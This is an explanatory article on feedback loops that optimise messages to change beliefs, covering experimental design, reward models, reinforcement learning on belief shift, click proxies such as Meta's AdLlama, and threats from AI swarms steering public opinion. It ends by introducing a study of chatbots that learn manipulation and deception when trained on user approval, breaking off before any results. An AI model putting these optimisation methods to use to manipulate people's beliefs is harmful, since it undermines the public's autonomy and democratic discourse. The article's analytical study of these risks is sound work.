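# Optimising Messages by Audience Feedback to Change Beliefs

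## How the feedback loop works

To optimise messages by audience feedback, an operator shows people content, measures what they believe afterwards, and uses the measurements to make the next content more persuasive. Election campaigns do this when they test advertisements on a sample of voters before buying airtime. AI researchers have similarly trained chatbots on records of which earlier conversations changed people's minds. The same method can be used to spread a falsehood or to talk people out of one. It has become a question for AI governance because software can now write the messages, hold the conversations and revise both with little human labour, so whoever runs such a system might be able to steer the opinion of a whole population.

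### Five parts and one cycle

The feedback loop has five parts. It starts from a target, the belief or attitude that the operator wants to bring about in a stated group of people. The second part is a source of messages, which may be a copywriter, an agency, or a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, so that it can write new text on request). The third is an audience, and the fourth is a measurement of what that audience believes, usually a survey question. The measurement produces a label, the recorded number that shows how well a message did. The fifth part is a rule for using the labels to decide what messages to produce next, which may be as crude as "drop the worst advertisement and order another like the best".

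Suppose a city wants its residents to support a new rail line and asks them to rate their support from 0 to 100. A computer randomly splits a sample of residents into three groups. One group sees message A, another sees message B, and a control group sees neither. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Round | Group | Average support afterwards | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control | 50 | |
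| 1 | Message A | 52 | 2 pp |
| 1 | Message B | 54 | 4 pp |
| 2 | New control | 51 | |
| 2 | B, unchanged | 54 | 3 pp |
| 2 | B, shortened | 53 | 2 pp |
| 2 | B, with cost figures added | 57 | 6 pp |

The persuasive effect is the average opinion of the people who got the message minus the average opinion of the control group. It is measured here in percentage points (pp), each of which is one step on the 0 to 100 scale. A rise from 50 to 54 is 4 pp, or 8 per cent in relative terms. Under the rule, A is discarded after the first round and new variants of B are written. After the second round, the version with cost figures becomes the basis for the third.

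The subtraction is meaningful because residents are assigned to groups at random. If the city had compared residents who chose to watch message B with those who skipped it, the watchers would probably have liked trains already. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, in ways the city has measured and in ways it has not, so a later gap comes from either the message or luck. The control group accounts for everything else that moves opinion. In the second round it stood at 51, perhaps because of a favourable news story that week. If the city had kept using the old figure of 50, it would have credited its best message with 7 points instead of 6.

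*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter design, in which control participants chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. Everyone therefore had a conversation, but only the treated groups were given an argument.

Chance affects the results more than is apparent from the table. The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out the answers are. If residents' answers have an SD of 25 points, a typical resident's answer is about 25 points above or below the average. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference between two group averages has an SD of 25 × √(2/1000), or about 1.1 points. Two equally good messages would therefore differ by up to 2.2 points in 19 trials out of 20. B's 2-point lead over A in the first round falls within that range, so the rule may have kept the wrong message. Halving the uncertainty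 requires four times as many people in each group, so detecting small differences between messages takes very large groups.

The SD also lets researchers compare effects measured on different scales. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) applies it to votes. If half the electorate backs a candidate, the SD of that yes-or-no measure is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, or 50 percentage points. A difference of 1.5 points between two advertisements can decide a close race, yet it is only 1.5/50 = 0.03 SD.

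### Belief, attitude and behaviour

A belief is what someone takes to be true (the line will cost two billion), an attitude is how strongly they favour or oppose something, and behaviour is what they do, such as voting for the line. Surveys measure the first two only approximately, and an operator who changes one does not necessarily change the others.

From 1942 to 1945, the psychologist Carl Hovland headed a War Department section that evaluated films for American troops (Shepard, *Carl Iver Hovland*, 1998). In 1949, the Social Science Research Council reported that the section's controlled experiments on the "Why We Fight" films had found sizeable gains in factual knowledge, smaller effects on opinion, and little or no effect on motivation.

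Recent work with chatbots finds a similar gap between attitude and action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots urged UK adults to sign real petitions. A conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, the effect on support for the petition was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). In the second experiment, instructing the chatbot to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support but the worst of eight ways to raise signatures (16.2 points, against 23.7 for an instruction combining all the techniques). Exploratory analysis suggested that this was because attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause,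 while signatures came mostly from people who already had.

Fifteen data points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and all eight instructions produced signatures. Still, a loop optimises for whatever label it is given, so one that used support as its label would have settled on the instruction that increased signing the least.

### From labels to new messages

In the rail example, a person could write the new variants of B. A language model can write them with little human effort, and developers can also build the labels into the model or the software around it.

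Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on chosen examples so that its output comes to resemble them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied 76,977 UK adults who discussed politics with chatbots. They fine-tuned models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from an earlier stage of the research. In this procedure, the labels are used only to select which conversations to copy. Because the training set contains no failures, it doesn't distinguish replies that worked from those that merely appeared in a successful conversation.

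Developers train a reward model on both successful and failed messages to predict the label a message would receive, then use it to score messages that no one has seen yet. The same team trained one on 56,283 conversations to predict changes of opinion. The chatbot then drafted 12 candidate replies at every turn (20 in a later experiment), the reward model scored them, and the software sent the person the highest-scoring draft. The chatbot itself does not change, so all the improvement comes from selecting among its drafts, and selection helps little if the drafts are nearly identical.

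Reinforcement learning scores a chatbot's outputs and adjusts the chatbot to produce more of what scores well. Under a belief-shift reward, the score is how far the listener's stated belief moved toward the target. This training can produce ways of arguing that appear in nobody's examples. It also needs a great many scores, so developers have a reason to get them from a reward model or a simulated audience, in which other language models play the listeners, rather than from people.

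### Three speeds of feedback

The fastest feedback comes within a conversation. A person objects to the cost of the railway, and the next reply addresses cost. The objection is itself a rough measurement, so no survey is needed. Researchers can also measure belief more finely. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tracks it at each turn, which shows whether persuasion builds early or late. The paper warns that such measurement could also be used to optimise manipulation.

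In the 2025 study, talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 pp further than reading a 200-word message by the same model, a gain of 41 per cent. Some of that gain comes from the extra material, because a conversation of several turns delivers far more than 200 words. In the 2026 contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues partly tested this by restricting one AI persuader to the message length and writing speed of expert debaters, while leaving it free to answer whatever the other person wrote. It did 4.2 pp worse than the unrestricted version. The volume of argument therefore seems to account for a good part of the apparent effect of responsiveness.

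The outcomes of finished conversations can change how later ones go. Fine-tuning and reward models both work this way, and people can try it too. In the same contest, 43 elite debaters spent two four-hour sessions reviewing their old transcripts. Each transcript was labelled with how far it had shifted the other person's attitude, and the debaters could see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp (margin of error −0.5 to +2.5). Each debater had only about 20 past conversations to study, a small and noisy sample compared with the tens of thousands behind the reward model, so the result is better evidence of the limits of human coaching than of the value of the labels.

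Over a campaign, staff test advertisements or slogans and read the results before deciding what to make or buy next. Hewitt and colleagues analysed 146 such experiments from the American elections of 2018 and 2020, in which 51 campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 respondents through the testing company Swayable. Common theories of what persuades people (attacking the opponent, offering new facts, provoking anger) predicted the results poorly, and features associated with success in one election were not associated with it in the next. This gives campaigns a reason to test their messages, but it also means that past results can become outdated.

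An operator can do all three at once by running a chatbot that adapts to each person, retraining it on last week's conversations and giving it slogans from this month's survey tests.

### What the loop is not

A ministry that prints a million leaflets but never finds out how readers responded has a target, messages and an audience, but no feedback loop. Automation alone does not create one. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), neither a flood of AI-written political content nor a set of fake accounts reposting central messages on a fixed schedule is by itself an adaptive influence operation. The paper also states that no one has yet proved that fully self-reinforcing networks are widely deployed.

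Social media feeds also use feedback loops, but typically to optimise for attention, measured by clicks and viewing time. This may still change users' opinions. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes an earlier mathematical model of one user and a simple recommender, in which recommendations made the user's opinions more extreme, the extreme opinions increased engagement, and the engagement led to more of the same recommendations. The model did not include a goal of moving the user towards any particular view. Clicks become part of a belief feedback loop only when an operator with a target belief uses them as a substitute for measuring belief, which is harder to observe.

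A belief loop uses audience feedback to adjust messages that are meant to bring people's beliefs closer to a target. The systems that *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) examines instead use feedback to fit a product to what users want. For instance, users rate a text summary, and the software revises it until it comes closer to what they wanted.

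An experiment can label a persuasive text with its measured effect. If the researchers stop there, they learn how much one message can do, but not how much a second or tenth round of feedback would add.

### The argument for mass control

The idea that such loops could govern public opinion predates chatbots. *Engineering the public* (2014) listed computational modelling, behavioural science and real-time experimentation on digital media among the new mechanisms affecting political campaigns and the public sphere. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. They describe groups of AI agents that keep up stable false identities, coordinate, and adapt to the responses they get. They project that, with enough signals, these agents may run millions of small tests and spread the winning variants at machine speed. Russia's human-staffed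 operation of 2016, they write, was limited by cost, pace and number of revisions. The full argument needs six premises.

1. Messages differ in effect. If all competent messages moved people equally, choosing among them would gain nothing.
2. An operator can measure the differences, with enough people and an honest enough label to tell a better message from a lucky one.
3. An optimiser, human or machine, can use the measurements to make better messages than it would have made without them.
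4. The gain holds outside the test, among people whom nobody is paying to read or listen.
5. The messages reach enough of the intended audience. Exposure is the term for whether a person received the content at all.
6. The change lasts until it matters, for example until polling day. Persistence is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later measurement.

The first three concern how a message is made, and the last three concern what happens after its release, where the quantities multiply. The best rail message had an effect of 6 pp in the test. If half of this effect remains outside the test, one resident in ten receives the message, and half of the change lasts until the vote, average support in the city rises by 6 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15 pp. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, and other values would give anything from zero to the full 6 pp. The calculation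 also covers only one sending of the message. An operator who could message the same residents every week might accumulate effects, if the tenth message still changes the views of people who have already received nine.

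## Defining the target and labelling success

Before sending the first message, an operator has to define success more exactly than "make residents friendlier to rail". An exact target specifies a proposition, a group of people, a direction or level, a size of change and a date. In the invented city's rail campaign, the target might be that by 1 May, registered voters' average agreement with "The city should build the new line" is at least 3 points higher on a 0–100 scale than it would have been without the campaign.

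If any part is missing, the operator can claim success too easily. Staff who have not fixed the proposition can report agreement with "Public transport matters", which most residents already endorsed, and if they have not fixed the group, they can count teenagers who cannot vote. A rise from 30 to 40 meets a target of "more support" but not "majority support". A rise of 0.2 also counts as "more", but is not worth the cost of the airtime. A jump in the hour after a video may have disappeared by polling day. The words "than it would have been" make the control group part of the target.

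In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues set chatbots targets of roughly this kind. Each chatbot argued for one stance from a politically balanced set of 707 on British political issues, and participants rated their agreement with written statements of that stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A campaign also needs to set a minimum effect to judge whether a message is worth paying for, whereas a research team doesn't, since it wants to find out how large the effect is.

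### Types of target

An operator may want to move each person away from their previous view, raise the group's average agreement, or bring a larger share of people past a threshold, such as 50 on the scale. The table gives invented answers for five residents, showing what each would say after reading only one of three messages.

| | Before | After A | After B | After C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 | 20 | 35 | 40 | 20 |
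| Resident 2 | 40 | 46 | 46 | 52 |
| Resident 3 | 45 | 49 | 49 | 53 |
| Resident 4 | 70 | 58 | 80 | 70 |
| Resident 5 | 80 | 67 | 90 | 80 |
| Average movement away from prior view | | **10** | 2 | 4 |
| Change in average agreement | | 0 | **10** | 4 |
| Residents above 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **4** |

Message A moves opponents and supporters in opposite directions, so everyone's view changes but the average stays the same. Message B raises the average by 10 points but takes no more residents past 50. Message C moves two of the five residents just past 50 and has no effect on the other three. A loop would keep a different message depending on its target.

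Moving people away from their prior view is a suitable target for researchers who want to know whether strongly held opinions can change at all. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) asked participants which political positions mattered most to them, then used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against each person's position. They found credible evidence that people became more convinced of their positions when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic, but did not detect this with milder arguments. This target is of little use to a city that wants its railway, because it would reward messages that turn supporters against the project.

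When everyone starts on the same side, moving people away from their prior view is the same as moving the average. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Such Science reported the average change in *New study finds that short dialogues with AI chatbots can reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20%*. In the first experiment, belief was 83.8 out of 100 before the conversation, so a 20 per cent fall is about 17 points. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024), instead reported that more than a quarter of participants crossed a threshold and became uncertain of their belief. Neither figure can be worked out from the other. An average fall of 17 points could mean that everyone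 dropped from 84 to 67 and still believed, or that a quarter of them dropped by 68 points and the rest did not change.

Threshold labels are common. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, participants counted as endorsing a claim if they rated its likelihood of being true above 50. According to the survey article *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Goldstein and colleagues found that 43.5 per cent of people agreed with the thesis of a propaganda article after reading a version written by GPT-3, compared with 24.4 per cent of those who read nothing. The campaign tests that Hewitt and colleagues analysed used stated vote choice, which is also all or nothing.

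A threshold is the natural choice for a yes-or-no decision, such as a vote, but the score then depends on how many people are already close to the threshold. If answers form a bell curve with an SD of 15 points centred on 50, a message that raises everyone's answer by 4 points adds about 10 percentage points to the share above 50. If the curve is centred on 30, the same increase adds only about 5. An operator comparing messages tested on two such audiences could easily choose the worse one.

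Human persuaders seem drawn to thresholds. *Choosing persuasion targets*, a study from Stanford's business school, found that people prefer to target someone they can turn from negative to positive, because that change looks larger and they expect it to affect behaviour more. At least sometimes, they could have had more impact by targeting people who were already leaning their way.

### Why one person's change is a poor label

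No real test could fill in the table above, because a resident who has read message A cannot then read message B unaffected by A, or return to having read neither.

Suppose that residents who start at 40 and get a message average 52 afterwards, while comparable residents who don't get it drift from 40 to 43. The average effect is 52 − 43 = 9 points. Maria, who got the message, also went from 40 to 52. The effect on her is her answer with the message minus the answer she would have given without it, which nobody can observe. Her conversation therefore can't be reliably labelled 12, her total change, or 9, her change minus the average drift. Without the message, she might have stayed at 40, which would make the effect 12 points. Or a colleague might have persuaded her to move to 55 that week, in which case the message lowered her answer by 3 points.

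A control group shows how the treated group as a whole would have answered without the message, but not how Maria would have. Her answers also vary even when her opinion is settled. If they vary with an SD of 8 points, the difference between two of them has an SD of 8 × √2, or about 11 points, so a rise of 12 can happen without any persuasion.

Individual changes are still usable in large numbers. The reward model in the 2025 experiments was trained on tens of thousands of conversations, enough for random errors to mostly cancel out. But the usual ways of measuring opinion also produce several errors that consistently lean in one direction, and these do not cancel out.

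### Changes that no message caused

People who give an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one the next time, because luck or mood helped make the first one extreme. This is called regression to the mean. If r is the correlation between answers in two rounds, the expected second answer is the group mean plus r times the distance of the first answer from that mean. With a mean of 50 and an r of 0.8, someone who answered 20 should answer 50 + 0.8 × (20 − 50) = 26 next time. An operator who recruits such strong opponents and compares their answers before and after a message will therefore see a gain of 6 points even if the message does nothing.

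Regression to the mean is a particular problem when the target is to move people away from their prior view, because a rise among opponents and a fall among supporters both count as success. For the five residents in the table, whose mean is 51, a blank page would have an expected score of 3.8, nearly as high as message C's 4. A control group recruited by the same rule regresses just as much, so subtracting its change removes the error.

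Ceiling effects, by contrast, hide real persuasion. A resident at 95 can rise by only 5 points, however good the message. This mattered for the petition experiments, in which prior supporters supplied most of the extra signatures but little of the attitude change. Hackenburg and colleagues measured support on a seven-point scale and defined prior supporters as those above 5. Supporters therefore had little room to rise, and the scale alone might have produced the pattern. The researchers checked and concluded that a ceiling effect did not explain it.

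Dropout can make a message look persuasive even when nobody has changed their mind. For example, 50 of 100 residents might score their support at 30 and the other 50 at 70, for an average of 50. If a hectoring message annoys 20 of the opponents so much that they close the survey, the remaining 80 residents average 55, and the message appears to have raised support by 5 points. A loop that scores only completed surveys would then write more messages like it.

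In the petition experiments, 4.0 per cent of participants in the first study and 2.9 per cent in the second left after random assignment, with no sign that the rate differed between AI models or persuasion strategies. These losses are too small to matter much. If the second study's losses were spread evenly between treated and control participants, its effect on signing would fall from 19.7 points to about 16 under the worst assumption, which is that every lost control participant would have signed and every lost treated participant would have refused. The campaign archive is harder to check because some of its experiments have incomplete records of who dropped out.

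The wording of the question can also change results. "Do you support the new line?" and "Should the city spend two billion on the new line?" will draw different levels of agreement, and a message about cost may do well on one and badly on the other. The number of steps on the scale matters too, since a resident who warms slightly to the railway may go from 60 to 64 out of 100 but tick the same box on a seven-point scale. If a city changes the wording between rounds, it can no longer tell whether a change in results came from the message or the question. But keeping the wording fixed risks later messages echoing the question's phrasing, so that people learn to agree with the sentence without changing their minds about the railway.

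Researchers usually want each person's earlier answer, because it explains much of the later one. If the two correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answer removes 0.8² = 64 per cent of the variance, and 360 people per group give the precision that would otherwise take 1,000. But asking twice could distort the second answer. *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments* (2023) describes how this could shrink effects, if people stick to their first answer to look consistent, or enlarge them, if people treat the repeated question as an invitation to revise. According to *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston compared designs in 2021 and found that asking before and after made estimates considerably more precise without biasing the average effect.

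### Answers given to please

Participants who work out what the experimenter hopes to find may give that answer to be helpful, a bias social scientists call a demand effect. A control group does not remove it if the treated participants can guess more than the controls can, for example because they have just heard ten minutes of argument for a railway. The danger grows with each round of a feedback loop, because a rule that keeps whichever message draws the most agreement may end up selecting messages that make the sponsor's wishes obvious.

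The main test of this worry, *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018), found surprisingly little evidence that people answer to please researchers. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experimental designs from across political science with more than 12,000 participants, and told a random subset what the experimenters were looking for. Those participants should have shown larger effects if they were answering to please, but they did not. Even offering some participants money to answer as the researchers expected did not consistently produce demand effects.

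One objection is that the participants may not have been reading. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, attributes to a researcher named Sood the view that people who skim an online survey will miss a hint about its purpose, so their failure to act on it is no evidence of sincerity. Inattention can't be the full explanation in persuasion experiments, because a person who ignores everything won't be persuaded either. But it limits how far the finding applies to chatbots. The people in the 2025 experiments talked about politics for an average of 9 minutes and 7 turns, though they could have stopped after 2 turns without losing their basic payment. They were clearly paying attention, which makes them better able to guess the desired answer than the typical survey participant.

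Researchers can also measure how much politeness could bias the results by telling some participants outright which answer they hope for and seeing how far the average moves. This gives a rough upper limit on the bias. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, a review of such methods in economics, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson say that good design normally makes demand effects manageable.

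Another defence against answers given out of politeness is to ask for something that takes more effort than ticking a box. In the petition experiments, participants counted as signatories only if they went to a separate page, entered their full name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and pressed the button. They could give up at any point. In the first study, participants could also donate part of a real bonus, and the persuaded group gave £0.08 more than the controls, or 4.9 percentage points more of the bonus. People sometimes sign and donate out of politeness too, especially in a study that is paying them, but politeness is less likely to explain the whole rise in signatures than it would be to explain an equal rise in ticked boxes.

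### Answers, beliefs, attitudes and acts

Even a sincere survey answer may not be about what the operator cares about. *Beliefs and Belief to Behavior Inferences* (2025), a reply by psychologists to critics of their theory, uses the sentence "Japanese cars are good" to show how easily beliefs and attitudes get mixed up. The sentence looks like a description, but it expresses an attitude because it evaluates the cars. "Japanese cars rarely break down" would express a belief. Two survey items that look alike can therefore measure different things.

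Some beliefs affect attitudes more than others. *Understanding Belief Behavior Correspondence* (Granados Samayoa and Albarracín, 2025) describes a long-standing account by Ajzen and Fishbein in which people combine their beliefs into something like a sum of expected values. In its simplest form, the attitude is the sum of b × e over all the beliefs a person holds about the object, where b is how likely they think some feature is and e is how good or bad they consider it. Suppose a resident thinks it 80 per cent likely that the line will cut traffic, which she values at +3, and 60 per cent likely that it will raise her taxes, which she values at −2. Her attitude is 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Convincing her that a tax rise is only 30 per cent likely would raise it to 1.8. Correcting her false belief about the number of stations wouldn't change her attitude if she doesn't care how many there are.

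This could explain a recurring finding in fact-checking research, summarised in *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), that corrections reliably change what people believe but barely affect their attitudes. The finished version of that study, *Beyond Belief Change* (Velez, Liu and Clifford, 2026), accepted by the *American Political Science Review*, tested whether fact-checkers had been correcting beliefs that mattered little to people's attitudes. A language model interviewed participants about an issue on which they had strong views and drew out a "focal belief" that they described as central to their attitude. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to receive a counterargument against the focal belief, a counterargument against a relevant belief the participant had not mentioned (a "distal belief"), or a placebo.

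Both kinds of counterargument weakened the belief they addressed, and that belief was still weaker ten days later. But the arguments against focal beliefs changed attitudes more, and the change lasted longer. Measuring success only by belief in the disputed claim, without asking about the attitude itself, might have made the two kinds look about equally successful.

Both experiments used online convenience samples. An argument against someone's stated reason also differs from one against an unmentioned reason in more than its weight. It answers something the person has just said, which may make it more engaging, and a person who has just lost their stated reason may feel some pressure to change their attitude to match. That pressure should fade quickly, so the durability of the change supports Velez, Liu and Clifford's explanation. For anyone running a loop, a short interview about why someone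 holds a view yields information that demographic data would not.

A message that changes beliefs may not change behaviour. In *Changing beliefs or changing behavior*, Lee and Albarracín (2026) describe the link between the two as often modest, variable and dependent on context, and the petition experiments suggest that the link between attitudes and behaviour is no more dependable. The first study found a near-zero correlation between a chatbot's effect on support and its effect on signing, but that analysis was exploratory. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the analysis for the second study and again found no clear relation across the eight persuasion strategies (r = 0.18).

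What participants learned seems to account for the difference. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, support for the petition rose more where people said they had learned more (r = 0.87), but learning was unrelated to the effect on signing (r = −0.15). The correlations were almost the same in the second study. In the first study, instructing the chatbot to supply facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for a random assortment of other instructions. The effects on signing were similar, at 12 points for the instruction to supply facts and 13 for the others.

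These correlations describe which approach worked best. They don't show that attitudes and acts are unrelated, since on average the conversations raised both. They are also imprecise. With eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, with only 7.5 points between the best and the worst, while their effects on support ran from 0.02 to 0.25 SD. A test of whether the signing effects differed at all gave a statistic of 22.4, where chance alone would give about 7, so roughly a third of the spread was probably noise, which pulls any correlation towards zero.

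On this evidence, an operator who wants signatures has less to gain from choosing the right strategy than one who wants support. The first study's effects on other actions were less consistent, so an effect on one action is an uncertain guide to the effect on another. Treated participants were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with the petition's sponsor rather than switch it to another charity. They also made 2.3 more clicks in a tedious task that earned money for the sponsor, but this effect lost statistical significance when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

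### Two hard cases

A resident has argued with the city's chatbot for ten minutes and wants her dinner. She types "fine, you've convinced me" and marks 70 instead of 40 to avoid more questions. Her belief and attitude have not changed, but the loop records a gain of 30. If other people do the same, optimising on their answers will make the next version of the chatbot more tiresome.

A later survey from a sender with no visible connection to the chatbot would help detect this. If she still answers 70 two weeks later, when there is nothing to escape from, something other than impatience probably explains her answer. If she answers 40 again, the result is ambiguous, because real changes of opinion also fade.

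The resident might even come to believe her insincere answer. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked people for their opinions on political issues and then led them to believe that they had given different answers. Some participants made up reasons for positions they had never taken, and their attitudes showed lasting changes. The resident's case is not quite the same, because she knows why she typed 70. But if she forgets the reason and remembers the number, her false label could become true by the date specified in the target.

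Another resident believes the line will cost four billion. When the city shows her the audited figure of two billion, she accepts it but opposes the line as firmly as before. This is a failure if the target was support for the line, but a complete success if the target was an accurate belief about the cost, and a public body correcting a rumour could reasonably stop there.

Her response fits the idea of a distal belief, because cost may never have been her reason. *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes* (2024) offers a rival explanation for cases like hers. It concludes that people engage in motivated reasoning, fitting new information to the attitude they already have, within the limits of what they can plausibly justify. If cost was never her reason, an argument about her real objection might change her mind, but if she is protecting a conclusion,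 she will find another justification when that one is refuted. To help tell which explanation applies, the city could ask for her reasons before showing her the figure and again afterwards. An objection she had already named would suggest that cost was never central, while one that appeared only after the correction would look more like motivated reasoning.

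## Clicks, approval and other substitutes for belief

In the rail example, the city asked thousands of residents for their opinion after every round. Few operators can afford to do that for long, so most adjust their messages using a substitute signal that is easier to observe than belief, and use surveys only as an occasional check.

### What it costs to ask

Advertising platforms come closest to measuring belief routinely. Google's *About Brand Lift* describes a survey that appears before YouTube videos. Google compares the answers of people who saw the advertisement with those of a control group, and calls the persuasive effect "lift". The tool is free, but according to Google's *Set up Brand Lift measurement*, an American advertiser must budget at least $10,000 for a ten-day campaign to ask one question, and $60,000 to ask three. Surveying can take two weeks. Google estimates that detecting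 a lift of 2 points requires at least 4,100 answers, and detecting a lift of half a point requires between 45,000 and 180,000.

*The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs* (Athey, Grabarz and colleagues, 2022) pooled 819 randomised experiments on vaccine advertisements that 174 public health organisations ran on Facebook and Instagram. On average, the advertisements raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points, at a cost of $3.41 per person influenced. The average campaign reached 13 million people, but Meta, which owns both platforms, capped the surveys, so the average experiment had only 1,861 answers. An experiment of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more, roughly ten times the average effect. Seventy of the 819 experiments produced a statistically significant result at the 5 per cent level, and chance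 alone would have produced about 41. If a ministry had expanded every campaign with a significant result, it would probably have chosen most of them because of chance.

The answers may also be biased. Meta did not survey people in the treated group who scrolled past the advertisement, but it could not exclude similar people from the control group. People who stop for a vaccine advertisement may already think better of vaccines. Athey and colleagues found the groups similar in observed characteristics, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out this bias.

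### What operators watch instead

| Signal | Cost to the operator | Arrives | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Nothing extra | Same day | Curiosity, or interest from people who already agree |
| Viewing time | Nothing extra | Immediately | A good joke, or a confusing sentence |
| Like, comment or share | Nothing extra | Hours to days | Anger, or loyalty to a side |
| Thumbs-up for a chatbot | Nothing extra | Seconds | Flattery |
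| Brand survey | A minimum advertising budget | Days to weeks | Luck in a small sample |

When success is measured by engagement, even hostile reactions can count towards it. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) used daily figures for each advertisement from Meta's dashboard. The broadest figure adds up clicks, reactions, comments and shares, so an angry reaction counts as much as a loving one. The researchers had to separate out the supportive reactions themselves.

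Some ways of arguing also attract more likes than others. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) found that moral appeals were associated with 2.1 per cent more likes on average, while logical appeals and appeals to authority were associated with fewer. Optimising messages for likes would therefore produce more moral appeals and fewer appeals to logic or authority. Yet in the petition experiments, telling a chatbot to supply facts was among the best ways to raise support. Videos and conversations may work differently, and the Brazilian figures are only correlations, but they give no reason to expect the most-liked message to be the most persuasive.

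The substitutes don't reliably agree with one another either. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* tested personalised advertisements on Meta's platforms and found that survey ratings of an advertisement's appeal could differ from the engagement it got.

In the invented city, suppose that staff show two advertisements to 10,000 residents each.

| | Teaser | Plain fact |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "What will the new line do to your street?" | "The new line will take 9,000 cars a day off Station Road" |
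| Clicks | 400 | 100 |
| Effect on people who click | 12 pp | 3 pp |
| Effect on people who don't | 0 | 3 pp |
| Persuasive effect overall | 0.5 pp | 3 pp |

The teaser gets four times as many clicks because it withholds the information that would persuade people. The 4 per cent who click see it and move by 12 points, which raises the average by only about 0.5 points (0.04 × 12). The other advertisement gives its argument to everyone who reads it, so few people need to click.

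Collecting more clicks would not help, because by the end of the day the city would already have overwhelming evidence for the wrong choice. With 10,000 views each, two equally attractive advertisements would rarely differ by more than 0.4 percentage points in click rate, and these differ by 3.

### AdLlama

Meta has trained a language model on clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, AdLlama, which suggests variations on an advertiser's text. The advertiser chooses which ones to run.

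Facebook advertisers were already testing several texts with the same picture, title and targeting settings. From these tests, the researchers built about 7 million pairs of texts that differed only in wording, and labelled the one with the higher click rate as better. They used the pairs to train a reward model that gives each text a score, r. The predicted probability that text 1 has the higher click rate is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), which is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and 73 per cent when text 1 leads by one point.

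The reward model picked the winner in about 57 per cent of pairs it had not seen, against 50 per cent for a coin toss. Noisy labels may partly explain why it did not do better. A text needed only 2,000 views to qualify, and at a click rate of 3 per cent, two equally good texts with that many views can easily differ by half a percentage point. Meta's delivery system also influenced who saw which text, so some texts may have won because of their audience.

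Reinforcement learning then adjusted AdLlama to write texts that the reward model scored highly. The training maximised

score − β × (drift from the starting model) − α × (length),

where β and α set the strength of the two penalties. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write texts that were too long. Even with both penalties, the score went on rising after the texts had begun to turn repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers dealt with this by choosing a version of the model from before the decline, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human ratings.

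A ten-week trial in early 2024 randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or an earlier model trained only to imitate selected examples. AdLlama raised the click rate from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent, a relative gain of 6.7 per cent, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 13 per cent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more ad variations, so some of the gain may have come from giving Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from.

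Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a substitute for purchases, which they say are usually the true goal but are too sparse, and therefore too noisy, to learn from. They did not measure belief, and they left out advertisements meant only to build awareness. The model learned from a single batch of past results and never from the public's response to its own texts, so the trial covers only one round of feedback. Jiang and colleagues suggest using the method for public awareness campaigns, for example on vaccination. A campaign that did so with click rates would risk training the model to write teasers, which can attract clicks without changing beliefs.

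### Training for approval

A thumbs-up for a chatbot's answer looks closer to a change of mind than a click does, because the user has at least read the answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers train a chatbot on this kind of feedback. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings, collected new conversations with the retrained version, and repeated the process.

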